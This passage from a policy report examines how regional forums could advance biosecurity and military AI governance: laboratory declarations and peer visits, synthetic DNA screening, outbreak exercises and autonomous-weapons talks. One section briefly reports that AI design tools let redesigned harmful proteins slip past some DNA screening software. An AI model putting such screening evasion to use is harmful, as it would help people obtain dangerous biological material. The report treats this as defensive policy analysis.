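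The content of the forms is best left alone. Diplomats last changed it in 2011, and only slightly, according to a United Nations transcript of a BWC session. Russia now wants a new declaration on military laboratories abroad, which is aimed fairly obviously at the United States. If a regional workshop discusses what the forms should contain, it will be drawn into that dispute.

### Letting neighbours see a laboratory

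Voluntary peer review goes further than written declarations by inviting experts from other countries to visit a laboratory. The host government chooses the laboratory and gives the experts its declaration to read beforehand. The experts tour the building, question the staff and compare what they find with the declaration. They then write a report, usually with the host's comments. France tried this in 2013. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg reviewed one another in 2015, and Morocco hosted a review in 2017.

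In November 2018, Georgia invited foreign experts to visit the Lugar Center, a public health laboratory near Tbilisi that Russia had accused of hosting secret American weapons work. Twenty-two people from 17 countries spent two days there and reported that the centre had been open with them. Russia declined to send anyone and kept making the accusation. The visit gave other governments a reason to doubt the Russian claims, but it could not persuade a government that had chosen not to take part. A two-day visit also cannot rule out work that the host has moved elsewhere.

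Two countries on reasonable terms should therefore arrange the first visit, at a civilian laboratory. They should agree in advance what visitors may photograph and which rooms are closed, because the hosts have legitimate secrets, including patients' records and the layout of the locks. Once a few such visits have gone well, a country under suspicion can invite visitors without seeming to admit wrongdoing.

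### Common lists, alerts and help

Members can also agree on a **list of dangerous agents** that every country will regulate. A laboratory holding a listed agent would need a licence, an inventory and checks on staff. Without a common list, an agent that one country keeps locked up may be stored in an ordinary freezer across the border. If the list is too long, hospital laboratories would have to treat every sample of a disease they see weekly as a security matter.

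Governments disagree sharply about the purpose of a list of biological agents. In the Biological Weapons Convention talks, exporting states want to remain free to refuse sales of equipment and materials, while importing states complain that refusals hold back their science. A forum is more likely to reach consensus if its list governs how members store agents in their own countries and does not cover exports.

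An **outbreak alert** can follow the model of the contact networks for cyber incidents, with longer deadlines and a health official as the first contact. It should give the place, the symptoms, the number of cases, the tests done so far and what remains unknown. Persuading a government to send it is the hard part. When South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, other countries banned flights from southern Africa within days. A finance minister who remembers those bans will want to wait for another test before an alert goes out. Forum members could promise that, for the first week or two after a prompt notice from a neighbour, they will impose no travel or trade ban beyond what the WHO advises. The promise would be voluntary and some members would break it, but it would address the fear of bans that makes governments delay.

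Governments may also hesitate to send samples abroad because the recipient might use them to make a vaccine that the sending country can't afford. In September 2026, WHO members were still negotiating terms for sharing pathogens and the resulting benefits, according to WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026). Meanwhile, a region can prepare a standard contract for moving samples between its own laboratories.

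Mutual assistance works best when it doesn't depend on assigning blame. Article VII of the BWC obliges parties to help a state that a violation has endangered, but only after the Security Council has decided that such a danger exists, and patients need help sooner than that. A regional arrangement could promise the same help whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate, and list in advance who can lend test kits, protective suits or a field laboratory. Officials should also settle customs clearance and the legal status of foreign doctors before an emergency, because these take longer to arrange than expected.

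### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies make DNA to order from a sequence the customer sends. Most customers are ordinary researchers, but somebody might order genetic material of a dangerous agent that they could not obtain otherwise. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with those of listed agents and check who the customer is. If something looks wrong, a trained employee asks what the order is for, and can refuse it or call the authorities.

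An industry group has run voluntary screening of synthetic DNA orders since 2009. However, a customer refused by one company can try another, perhaps in a country without rules. The United States moved in 2024 to require federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, but a new administration ordered a rewrite of the policy in May 2025. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025.

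An ARF or OAS measure could be much lighter. Members might agree on a minimum list of agents, a basic customer check, a period for keeping records and an office in each country that companies can call with concerns. They could require publicly funded laboratories to buy from companies that comply, which would give suppliers a commercial reason to comply without a new law. Each office could also warn its counterparts about refused orders, although privacy law would limit what it could share. Common rules wouldn't bind sellers outside the region and would work poorly for machines that let laboratories make short pieces of DNA themselves. They would still make it harder for buyers to avoid checks by shopping around among neighbouring countries, which is the easiest route.

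### What regions have built

| Body or programme | Start | Known money | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN Centre for Public Health Emergencies and Emerging Diseases (ACPHEED) | Announced November 2020 | Japanese pledge of US$50 million | Three-year plan of May 2026; founding agreement then unsigned |
| ASEAN Biological Threats Surveillance Centre (ABVC) | Active by 2020 in an earlier form | Canadian support; no figure known | Outbreak monitoring and risk reports |
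| Network of ASEAN Chemical, Biological and Radiological Defence Experts | 2018 | No figure known | Contacts and meetings among military specialists |
| ARF training on exercises against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) terrorism | 20–22 January 2026 | No figure known | One course; no published results known |
| Africa CDC biosafety and biosecurity initiative | 2019 | No overall figure known | Common legal framework, training of biosafety staff |
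| OAS work on Security Council resolution 1540 | Biological project from 2019 | About €2.7 million from the EU | Help with laws, training, reviews between countries |
| EU CBRN Centres of Excellence | 2010 | About €100 million for 2010–13 | National plans, training and equipment in some 60 countries |
| Southeast Asian biosecurity dialogue (Track 2) | Mid-2010s | US defence funding | Meetings of experts and serving officials in a private capacity |

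ACPHEED, ASEAN's planned centre for public health emergencies and emerging diseases, shows how long a consensus organisation can take to build something that every member wants. ASEAN's leaders announced it on 12 November 2020, during the pandemic (Fernando, 2020, *ASEAN Center for Public Health Emergencies and Emerging Diseases (ACPHEED)*). In August 2022, ASEAN said the centre would have a secretariat in Bangkok and launch officially that November (JAIF, 2022, *ASEAN Opens Secretariat for Medical Emergencies in Thailand*). Three years after that announcement, the EU's disease agency described the centre as still "being set up" (ECDC, 2025). In May 2026, ASEAN's leaders again welcomed its "planned establishment" (Manila Bulletin, 2026, *ASEAN pushes stronger regional healthcare, AI-driven health systems amid pandemic threats*).

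Part of the difficulty is that three countries share the centre, with Vietnam handling prevention, Indonesia detection, and Thailand response and public communication. Their staff met in Phuket from 19 to 21 May 2026 for the RuamJai Exercise, which was closer to a planning workshop than a simulated outbreak. *First time in ASEAN! OICDDC Unites All ACPHEED Pillars* (2026), from Thailand's Department of Disease Control, reports the problems they found, including gaps in daily coordination, no shared data platform and unclear rules on when a cross-border emergency should activate the centre. The staff agreed on quarterly meetings, a common data platform, activation triggers and standard agreements for transferring specimens. They can start on all of these before governments sign the founding agreement.

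This is encouraging, though the department was reporting on its own event, and a workshop can't solve the centre's funding problem. In *Regional health security architecture in ASEAN countries*, Miyano, Nozaki and colleagues (2026) compared the centre with its European, African and Gulf counterparts. They consider sustainable financing paramount because ASEAN cannot legislate and has little power to raise money. The Japanese pledge reported in VietnamPlus' *Japan pledges 50 million USD investment for ASEAN public health centre* would help to build the centre, but the centre would still need funding every year afterwards.

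The OAS project is based on Resolution 1540, which has required every state since 2004 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. The OAS can cite this binding obligation when it asks a member to pass a law on laboratory security. Latin American states have also reviewed one another's work under the resolution, starting with Chile and Colombia in 2017. Africa CDC has an advantage over the other bodies because it both investigates outbreaks and promotes laboratory security.

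The EU programme reaches the most countries. Partner countries form regional groups, one of which has a secretariat in Manila, and each country appoints a team from several ministries, which directly addresses the division between health and security. In 2018, eight years after the programme began, the EU's auditors found that many countries had still not finished assessing their needs. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security convenes a much smaller Southeast Asian dialogue. Its participants come from Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and the United States, and they can discuss a laboratory accident more frankly than a delegation can. None are Chinese, so the dialogue can't do much about the suspicions that matter most.

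### Atlantic Storm, and a version for rivals

Most official exercises leave little public record, but Atlantic Storm is fully documented. The Center for Biosecurity of the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center and two partners ran it in Washington on 14 January 2005. Serving and former politicians and officials played the leaders of North American and European governments. Madeleine Albright, a former US secretary of state, played the American president, and Gro Harlem Brundtland, who led the WHO until 2003, played its head.

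In the scenario, the leaders had gathered for a security summit when reports of smallpox began to arrive from several European countries and later from the United States. Smallpox no longer exists in nature, so they soon knew that someone had released it. Over the day they had to decide:

- *What was happening.* Reports from different countries were incomplete and changed by the hour.
- *Who would get vaccine.* Some countries held enough for everybody and others enough for a small fraction. Turkey asked its allies for help.
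- *Whether to close borders.* Closure might slow the disease, but it would also stop trade and the movement of medical staff.
- *What to tell the public.* Leaders who gave conflicting advice would frighten people in one another's countries.

The organisers concluded that leaders can't create a response system in the middle of a crisis. The players had no agreed way to share vaccine and expected more of the WHO than its powers and budget allowed. Players with enough vaccine for their own people had to explain why they should give any away. COVID-19 later led to much the same arguments about vaccines and borders, which is some evidence that the exercise covered the right questions.

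The exercise is more than twenty years old, was unofficial, and involved only friends, none of whom suspected each other. For a forum such as the ARF, an organiser could keep the four decisions and change the disease to one that also occurs naturally. For example, severe pneumonia could break out among dock workers near a border, thirty kilometres from a military medical laboratory in the neighbouring country.

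On day two, the health ministry has to choose between warning the neighbour and waiting for test results. By day four, a newspaper has blamed the laboratory, and the laboratory's government has to decide whether to offer a visit. On day six, a third country offers better tests but wants samples in return. On day nine, the evidence favours a natural origin but isn't conclusive, and the two foreign ministers have to agree on a sentence that both can read out. Each team would need people from the health, foreign and defence ministries and the police. The organiser should note when each first spoke to the others, because a long delay, such as a doctor and diplomat not talking until day five, would reveal a weakness in the team's coordination.

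The people who attended the January 2026 ARF course on how to write exercises would be the obvious choice to write one, and running an exercise would be the natural next step for the course's co-chairs.

### Where AI enters

Officials have two main worries about AI and biology. Chatbots may give beginners knowledge that used to require years of training, and tools for designing biological molecules may produce dangerous sequences that DNA companies' screening fails to recognise.

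The best direct test of whether AI helps beginners is a randomised trial that the research group Active Site ran in mid-2025. Active Site gave 153 people with little experience a series of laboratory tasks. Some could use AI models, and the rest could use only the internet. About one in twenty people in each group completed the full sequence, although the AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The trial suggests that handling materials is harder than finding instructions. It was too small to rule out a moderate benefit from AI, and the models are now more than a year old, so it can't show how much current ones would help. It also provides little evidence about people who already have training.

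The evidence on screening is more worrying and easier to act on. Microsoft researchers reported in October 2025 that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that some companies' screening software missed them. They told the software's makers before publishing, and an update caught most of the redesigned sequences but not all. The researchers tested the designs only on computers, so nobody knows how many would have worked. Any common screening standard therefore needs a date for its next revision and a confidential way to report gaps, which a forum can discuss without going into the technical details.

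AI has also come up in the BWC talks. In August 2026 their chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico S. Duque Estrada Meyer, cited reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not found in nature (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026). He saw both medical promise and danger in such work. The best-known published example, from 2025, involved viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to people.

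No regional forum appears to have adopted a measure aimed at AI and biology together. The Manila plan's biological lines don't mention AI. The EU has gone further with its 2025 code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models, under which developers are expected to assess whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. Companies may sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. A forum without developers among its members could still add an AI question to its existing work. For instance, it could ask DNA companies at a screening workshop what they have changed since 2025.

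### The treaty talks, and what a region can do meanwhile

The BWC working group that the parties set up in 2022 was meant to finish in December 2025 but closed that month's session without a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). It met again in February and August 2026, and its last session is due in Geneva on 7–11 December, followed by the annual meeting of the parties on 14–16 December. A review conference in 2027 will consider whatever the group recommends.

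The draft would create two standing mechanisms, one to review scientific developments and one to arrange cooperation and assistance, but no verification system. Its verification clauses mostly describe what later discussions should cover, and delegations settled nearly all of these clauses in August.

By the end of that session, the treaty's support unit calculated that delegations had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). However, agreement on each paragraph depends on agreement on the whole document, so one objection in December could undo all of it. The remaining passages are also the ones people have argued about for years. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), by an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, singles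 out controls on transfers as deeply contested.

Iran and Russia had raised objections at earlier sessions. In August the United States was also alone in its position on several points, including whether donors such as the EU, which is not a party, may contribute to the assistance fund. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, said he was optimistic but warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". The building may also matter a little. Guthrie thought that the small rooms near the August venue had helped delegates to bargain, and that bargaining had been harder in the temporary building, which UNODA's *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention, Tenth Session* gives as the venue for the December session.

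A region doesn't have to wait for the outcome of the December talks. Declarations for 2026 are due on 15 April 2027 regardless, and peer visits, alerts and exercises need no change to the treaty. If the parties agree on an assistance mechanism, countries that have already listed what they need and what they can lend will be able to use it at once. According to CBW Events (2026), the draft provides for a single portal for such requests and offers, with voluntary funding. A regional list could be submitted directly to that portal. If the talks fail, neighbours will still be able to use the list to help each other.

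Sponsors should be careful with wording, though, because disputes in Geneva carry over into regional forums. In August the United States wanted to delete a mention of the Tianjin guidelines, principles for scientists' conduct that Chinese and American institutions helped to write, while China would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". An ARF workshop on responsible science could use much of the guidelines' content without naming them in its title.

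A regional verification system would be a mistake even if the talks collapse. It would need the same consensus that states have failed to reach in Geneva since 2001, when an earlier attempt at a binding protocol ended, and most forums have no inspectors to send. The ASEAN Regional Forum's non-proliferation meeting could play a more modest role as a place to discuss the disagreements. It usually takes place in spring, probably before the review conference, and several of the governments at odds in Geneva can attend. After December they will know which paragraphs divided them, and they can discuss those without having to agree on a text by the end of the meeting.

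## Using a regional forum for military AI and arms control

Governments have banned biological weapons but not weapons that choose their own targets. The ASEAN Regional Forum (ARF) includes some governments that want a treaty against these weapons and others that think the existing laws of war are enough.

A sponsor has to decide what it wants the region to produce. Neighbours can write a treaty that binds them on their own territory, agree on what to ask for in global negotiations, or compare how their armed forces buy, test and use AI. A treaty would change the most but is the hardest to get. Rivals can start comparing practices without first agreeing on what the law should be, although this changes less.

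### A treaty for one region

The usual model for a regional treaty is the nuclear-weapon-free zone. The states of a region promise never to make, acquire or host nuclear weapons, and they let inspectors check their nuclear plants. They then ask the nuclear powers to sign an attached protocol promising not to use nuclear weapons against them. The states' own promises hold whether or not the nuclear powers sign.

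Latin American governments began negotiating a nuclear-weapon-free zone after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and opened the Treaty of Tlatelolco for signature in 1967. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that the parties' uranium and plutonium stay in civilian use, and a small permanent agency in Mexico City oversees the treaty. By 1979, the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) had all ratified a protocol committing them not to use nuclear weapons against the parties. Argentina, Brazil and Chile took until 1994 to join the treaty fully, and Cuba took until 2002.

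Southeast Asian governments signed ASEAN's *Treaty on the Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone* in Bangkok in December 1995, and it took effect in March 1997. It bars the parties from stationing, transporting or testing nuclear weapons in the zone, and from dumping radioactive waste at sea. Their foreign ministers oversee the treaty through a commission, which renews its plan of action every five years.

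None of the five powers appears to have signed the Southeast Asian protocol. NTI's *Southeast Asian Nuclear-Weapon-Free-Zone (SEANWFZ) Treaty (Bangkok Treaty)*, which NTI stopped updating in April 2026, lists no signatures. The China–ASEAN summit on 16 November would have been an obvious place to announce a signing, but Global Times' *China-ASEAN Summit yields progress on FTA, AI co-op* (2026) does not include one among the outcomes.

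The nuclear powers object that the Southeast Asian zone covers continental shelves and exclusive economic zones, whose limits in the South China Sea are in dispute, and they worry about restrictions on the passage of their ships. They also object that the protocol would stop a submarine inside the zone from firing a nuclear weapon at a target outside it. The Latin American protocol commits the powers only to not using or threatening to use nuclear weapons against the zone's members. The Diplomat's *Can the Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone Bring China and the US* (2025) attributes much of the delay to ambiguity in the Southeast Asian treaty, for example over transporting weapons through the region.

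The two regions also negotiated differently with the nuclear powers. The powers attached their own interpretations when they joined the Latin American protocol, and some reserved the right to reconsider their commitments if a member of the zone attacked them with a nuclear power's help. ASEAN wanted all five powers to sign its protocol together without reservations. It says the obstacle is the reservations of Russia, France and the United Kingdom, while NTI blames American and French objections more. In July 2023 ASEAN agreed to explore letting a willing power sign alone if it first promised in writing to make no reservations.

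China is the most likely to sign first. Malaysia's foreign minister said in July 2025 that Beijing would sign the treaty once the documents were ready, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China will sign nuclear-free zone treaty ‘without reservations’, says Tok Mat* (2025). He also said that Russia had agreed to sign and that the United States was reviewing the treaty, according to The Daily Star's *Nuclear weapon-free zone*.

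ASEAN has received similar assurances before. In 2016 the five powers declared themselves ready to sign "at the soonest possible time" (Carnegie Endowment, 2017). China has said since 1999 that it is ready, but only if the treaty does not affect its territories and maritime zones, according to ISEAS, a Singaporean research institute. Several ASEAN members dispute what those zones are, so China could sign "without reservations" and still attach a major statement of how it interprets the treaty.

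A region that wants outside powers to respect a zone restricting AI weapons would probably do better to accept imperfect promises, as Latin America did from the nuclear powers for its nuclear-weapon-free zone. Latin America has had those promises for decades, while Southeast Asia held out for better ones for its own zone and has none.

### Why software is harder to keep out of a region

A nuclear-weapon-free zone can work because making a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which are difficult to produce and which inspectors can measure. An armed drone that needs an operator's permission to fire may have the same body, camera and explosive as one that doesn't. The difference may be a setting or software that a crew could change in minutes, so an inspection would reveal little about how the drone behaved even a day later. AI that helps commanders choose targets may run on a server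 outside the region, thousands of kilometres away.

A zone restricting AI weapons would also require its members to give up more. Most states in the nuclear-weapon-free zones renounced weapons they neither had nor planned to build, but many of the same governments want military AI to guard coastlines, shoot down drones or make up for a shortage of soldiers. Promises from states outside the zone would also be harder to secure. The nuclear zones sought them from the five legally recognised nuclear-weapon states, whereas armies can already buy drones with autonomous functions from Türkiye, Iran or China. Armed groups, which do not sign protocols, can also adapt commercial drones.

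A treaty can be useful even if nobody can verify it. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and in 1995 states banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them widely. A region could promise not to deploy weapons that can attack people without a human approving each attack. Latin America is the most plausible place for such a treaty because most of its governments already want a global one. But they rarely fight one another, and few of them build these weapons, so a treaty there would do more to set a precedent than to protect them.

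### A common position for global talks

Several regions have instead agreed on what they want from the UN and from the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

| Text | When and where | Who agreed to it | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belén Communiqué | February 2023, Costa Rica | More than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states | Urgent negotiation of a binding treaty |
| CARICOM declaration | September 2023, Trinidad and Tobago | States of the Caribbean Community | A binding treaty |
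| Freetown Communiqué | April 2024, Sierra Leone | States of the West African community, ECOWAS | Prompt negotiation of a binding treaty |
| Joint statement on AI in defence | February 2025, Malaysia | ASEAN's defence ministers | Cooperation and exchange of experience on defence AI |

The states that met in Belén wanted a treaty with both "prohibitions and regulations". Supporters of this approach usually want to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict or control, and many also want to ban those that target people. Other autonomous weapons would stay legal, with limits on where, for how long and against what targets armies may use them.

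Unlike the other three texts, the ASEAN statement covers AI across the whole defence sector, including uses unrelated to weapons, and does not call for a treaty. Defence ministers, who have to buy and operate these systems, wrote the statement, whereas diplomats led the work on the other three. ASEAN governments also have different views on a treaty, and the Philippines has campaigned for one.

UN drafts reflect the regional texts only slightly. In December 2023, the General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The preamble acknowledges the conferences in Costa Rica and in Trinidad and Tobago. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views but did not open treaty negotiations.

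It is harder to show that the texts changed any votes. In 2022, before the Belén meeting, a group including Argentina, Costa Rica, Nigeria, the Philippines and Sierra Leone proposed a path to a new treaty in Geneva. Costa Rica and Sierra Leone then hosted two of the regional conferences, so the regional positions seem to have grown out of existing national campaigns. ECOWAS was also losing the West African governments that most needed persuading. Mali voted against the 2023 resolution and Niger abstained, and by the time of the Freetown meeting both had announced that they were leaving the bloc.

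A common position probably helps small states most. Afina reports in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* that, during consultations in 2025, governments told UNIDIR that lacking a national policy on military AI had kept them from endorsing international texts. A delegate whose ministry has no specialist can cite the regional text in place of a national policy. The regional texts have had no visible effect on the governments with the largest military AI programmes. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution but against its successor in 2025, and Russia opposed both.

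None of the three calls for a treaty came from a forum that includes a major military power. The Latin American states adopted theirs at their own conference rather than in the Organization of American States (OAS), which includes the United States. An attempt to get the same text through the ARF or the OSCE would fail, because Russia and the United States would both have to consent.

### The case for a ban and the case against new rules

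Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons believe that a machine should not decide to kill a person. A sensor can match a shape or a heat pattern, but it may not recognise that a soldier is trying to surrender or that a man with a rifle is a farmer guarding his goats. If the weapon makes a mistake, the commander and the manufacturer can blame each other. Cheap autonomous weapons could also spread to gangs and insurgents, which worries many African and Latin American governments more than a war between states. Two opposing automated forces could escalate a clash before anyone understood what had started it.

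These governments want rules soon, because armies rarely give up weapons they have bought and trained with. They distrust voluntary principles, which the best-armed states can apply as they please. In the 2025 consultations, several Latin American and Caribbean states also objected to describing greater lethality as an "opportunity" of responsible AI, because they thought this contradicted the idea of responsibility.

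Governments that oppose new rules, including Russia, India and the United States, have given different reasons, but most start from existing law. A commander who launches a weapon that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians already breaks the laws of war, whether or not it uses AI. A new treaty would need to define an autonomous weapon, and a careless definition could outlaw the defensive guns that warships have used for decades to shoot down missiles faster than a sailor could react. Nobody could verify compliance, so a ban might give states that cheat a military advantage over those that disarm.

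They also see humanitarian benefits in the technology. Image recognition might help a crew tell an ambulance from a troop carrier, and uncrewed vehicles keep soldiers away from danger. A small country beside a large one may see autonomous boats as the only coastguard it can afford. India has warned that new rules could keep useful technology from developing countries. Some participants in 2025 went further and argued that adopting military AI within the law is the responsible course, given how wars are now fought.

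Neither side has much public evidence of how reliably these weapons behave in combat. They also disagree about whether a rule can restrain states that reject it or could secretly break it. Each side can find some support in the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. In quieter years, the United States largely followed the treaty despite never joining. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, felt threatened and gave notice that they were leaving.

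### The regional consultations on military AI

A dialogue on practice lets governments on both sides of this argument work together. The best-documented attempt is the series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea launched in The Hague in 2023. Before the next two summits, the organisers held five regional consultations each year.

| Region | 2024 | 2025 | Prominent concerns |
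|---|---|---|---|
| Asia, with the Pacific in 2025 | Singapore, 27 February | Seoul, 20–21 May | Security at sea; tests of imported systems |
| Europe and North America | Online, 30 May | Geneva and online, 5 June | Demand for rapid production since the invasion of Ukraine |
| Middle East and neighbouring regions | Istanbul, 23 May | Islamabad, 17–18 June | Nuclear escalation; holding armed groups to account |
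| Africa | Nairobi, 6 June | Nairobi, 27–28 August | Armed groups getting AI |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Santiago, 14 June | New York and online, 8–9 December | Organised crime; preventing harm |

Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher, attended all ten meetings and wrote the reports on them. She writes in *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* that four of the 2024 consultations began with a day of scenarios run by the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation. Participants discussed, for instance, what might follow if a country bought a surveillance system from abroad, or if officers had to decide quickly in a tense situation. Governments then compared their policies, readings of the law and priorities.

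The 2025 meetings were more practical. In a tabletop exercise, participants bought AI systems for an imaginary army and then dealt with the consequences of using one. The system first caused unintended harm while working exactly as instructed, and later it malfunctioned. Including both cases was sensible, because a neighbouring state may be as alarmed by a system that follows a bad instruction as by one that breaks down.

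Governments in all the regions wanted military AI to comply with international law, people to remain accountable for it, and countries that lack experts to get help. These aims are easy to agree on, but governments differed when they explained what they meant. African governments worried about armed groups and approached the problem partly through the continent's human rights charter. In Latin America, where armies often help the police and build infrastructure, the organisers added border security and organised crime to the discussion. Some governments in Asia wanted to use AI to strengthen their maritime defences.

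In the 2025 exercise, participants also voted on which assurances an army should demand when it buys an AI system. For software that advises commanders, these were some of the results:

| Assurance | Africa | Asia-Pacific | Europe and North America | Latin America and Caribbean | West Asia and Middle East |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated legal reviews | 17.1% | 17.9% | 16.1% | 18.5% | 17.6% |
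| Review by an independent third party | 2.3% | 1.1% | 16.1% | 11.1% | 4.4% |
| Complete control of maintenance | 14.7% | 4.2% | 3.2% | 0% | 14.7% |

Every region gave legal reviews almost the same share of its votes, but the regions differed much more on letting an outsider check the system. Some participants in Islamabad explained that government laboratories do much of the region's research and that states wanted to keep control of their data. The figures reflect only the preferences of the people who attended, and the regions did not agree on legal reviews for every technology. For electronic warfare systems, the share of votes for legal reviews ranged from 3% to 23.3%. Even so, legal review looks like a promising subject for a forum whose members agree on little else.

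### What reached the summits

South Korea drew on the 2024 consultations in preparing the *Blueprint for Action* for that September's summit in Seoul. African participants later welcomed its recognition that armed groups might obtain military AI. Some Latin American states refused to endorse it, partly because they feared that its reference to nuclear weapons would make those weapons seem legitimate.

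The next summit met in A Coruña, Spain, on 4–5 February 2026. Its outcome document, *Pathways to Action*, by REAIM, includes several ideas from the 2025 consultations. It calls on governments to consider voluntary confidence-building measures (CBMs), crisis communications, directories of contacts and regional centres of expertise, and to protect military data from terrorist groups. There is no way to show that the consultations put these ideas in the document, since most were already in circulation and the Latin American meeting ended only eight weeks before the summit. The clearest effect may have been on national policy. African participants reported that many of their governments had started or revised AI strategies between the two rounds, and they credited the 2024 meetings with helping.

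Support for the REAIM summit texts has fallen. More than 50 states endorsed the first, including the United States and China. More than 60 endorsed the second, including the United States but not China. By 26 February 2026, only 40 of the 85 states that attended the A Coruña summit had endorsed the third, and neither the United States nor China was among them, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026).

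In that commentary, Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu argue that the summits remain relevant despite the missing powers, because two middle powers started them and can keep them going. They are more worried about the fall in total support, which they link to a long delay before the third summit and to worsening US relations with China and Europe. They reject the idea that the UN's work on military AI drew states away, since the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the UN resolutions.

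A state may also stay off the list for administrative reasons. In the consultations, some governments said that they had seen the 2024 text only at the summit, or that organisers had sent separate invitations to competing ministries. Such problems could explain why a small country didn't endorse a document, but they are a less convincing explanation for Washington and Beijing, which both endorsed one in 2023. They probably decided that even a voluntary text wasn't worth supporting. They still seem willing to discuss the subject, since Trump and Xi reportedly agreed in November 2026 that humans should stay involved in military decisions. They may prefer to deal with each other directly rather than alongside 83 other governments.

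A regional forum could avoid some of the problems participants had with the summits. They complained that the hosts chose whom to invite, the procedures were unclear, the process seemed Western-led and nobody kept track of earlier work. The ARF has a fixed list of participants and written procedures, and both powers attend. It also has trouble with record-keeping, but using it would mean governments don't have to create and pay for another institution.

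### Measures a forum could adopt now

Exchanging doctrine on military AI is the easiest place to start. Each government would write two or three pages saying whether its armed forces have an AI policy, who may approve a weapon that selects targets, how operators are trained and which office answers questions. OSCE states already exchange information about conventional forces under the Vienna Document. The ASEAN Regional Forum (ARF) collects yearly security statements from its participants and could add military AI to them.

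Exchanging written policies would help an officer who has to interpret a neighbour's behaviour. If the neighbour has declared that its patrol boats never fire without a human order, a shot from one of them is either a serious decision or a serious fault, and the officer knows to ask whether a human ordered it. However, a written policy doesn't prove that soldiers follow it, and a state may leave out whatever matters most.

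**Comparing legal reviews** would be more useful and only slightly harder. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to check whether international law would forbid a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States, India and Pakistan are not parties, but a state can carry out such reviews anyway. AI makes the reviews more difficult because an update can change how a weapon behaves after lawyers have approved it.

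The forum could already hold a workshop on a hypothetical drone. Each delegation would bring a military lawyer and an engineer, who would decide what test results they needed before approving the drone. The organisers would then announce that the manufacturer had retrained its target-recognition software on pictures from a different climate. The delegations would discuss whether the army needs a new review and who in the army would know about the change. Governments could compare their answers without revealing anything about real weapons. Taking part would not require supporters of a ban to concede that reviews are enough, or opponents to accept a new rule.

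**An incident line** would be more valuable in a crisis but take longer to set up. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet pact to prevent clashes at sea. Participants in the 2025 consultations also suggested incident reporting based on cyber and maritime practice.

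Suppose a navy loses contact with an uncrewed boat that is heading towards a neighbour's waters. The navy's duty officer could call the neighbour, give the boat's last position, say whether it is armed, and explain that nobody ordered it to go there. The neighbour could then tow the boat away instead of sinking it. But the officer might be lying, and some navies would hate to admit that they had lost control of their equipment. They might also fear that the neighbour would keep the boat and take it apart.

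The ARF's existing cyber directory would not be enough, because its contacts are not naval officers and may not answer at night. The forum could agree now on a voluntary list of military duty desks and a short standard message, and test both in an exercise about a stray boat. Its Defence Officials' Dialogue would be a natural place to do this, and a sponsor could cite the Manila plan's line on military AI. A promise to return captured craft, or to keep autonomous vessels out of disputed waters, would take much longer because governments would read it as a statement about who owns the water.

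**Human control of nuclear decisions** has the highest stakes of these measures and is the least likely to succeed in a large forum. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Some participants in the consultations saw this as "low-hanging fruit" that other nuclear states could also affirm.

So far they have not done so together. In 2025 every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a UN resolution about the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons, according to RSIS. *Pathways to Action* does not mention nuclear weapons. RSIS's *The 2026 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference* reports that the conference ended without agreement, for the third time in a row.

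The ARF is an unusually good place to discuss military AI and arms control because almost every nuclear-armed state is represented. Since the United Kingdom joined in July 2026, seven of the nine have taken part in their own right, and the European Union represents France, which leaves only Israel outside. But the forum is a poor place to reach an agreement, because any participant could block a joint commitment, and North Korea or Russia might do so for reasons unrelated to AI.

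The chair could instead invite each nuclear-armed participant to make its own statement that a human will always take the final decision to use nuclear weapons, and attach the statements to the meeting's report. Participants would not have to negotiate a common text. The American, Chinese and Russian leaders have already jointly declared that a nuclear war "must never be fought", according to CNA's *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), so a statement on human control would be a fairly small further step.

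Such a statement would not cover the use of AI to sort radar data, estimate the size of an incoming attack or recommend a response. A leader with six minutes to decide might approve the recommendation without questioning it, and no other government could check how much the leader had relied on the AI. The forum's experts could usefully discuss those earlier steps in a Track 1.5 meeting, starting with how an officer can tell that a warning system is wrong.

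## Using a regional forum for frontier AI safety

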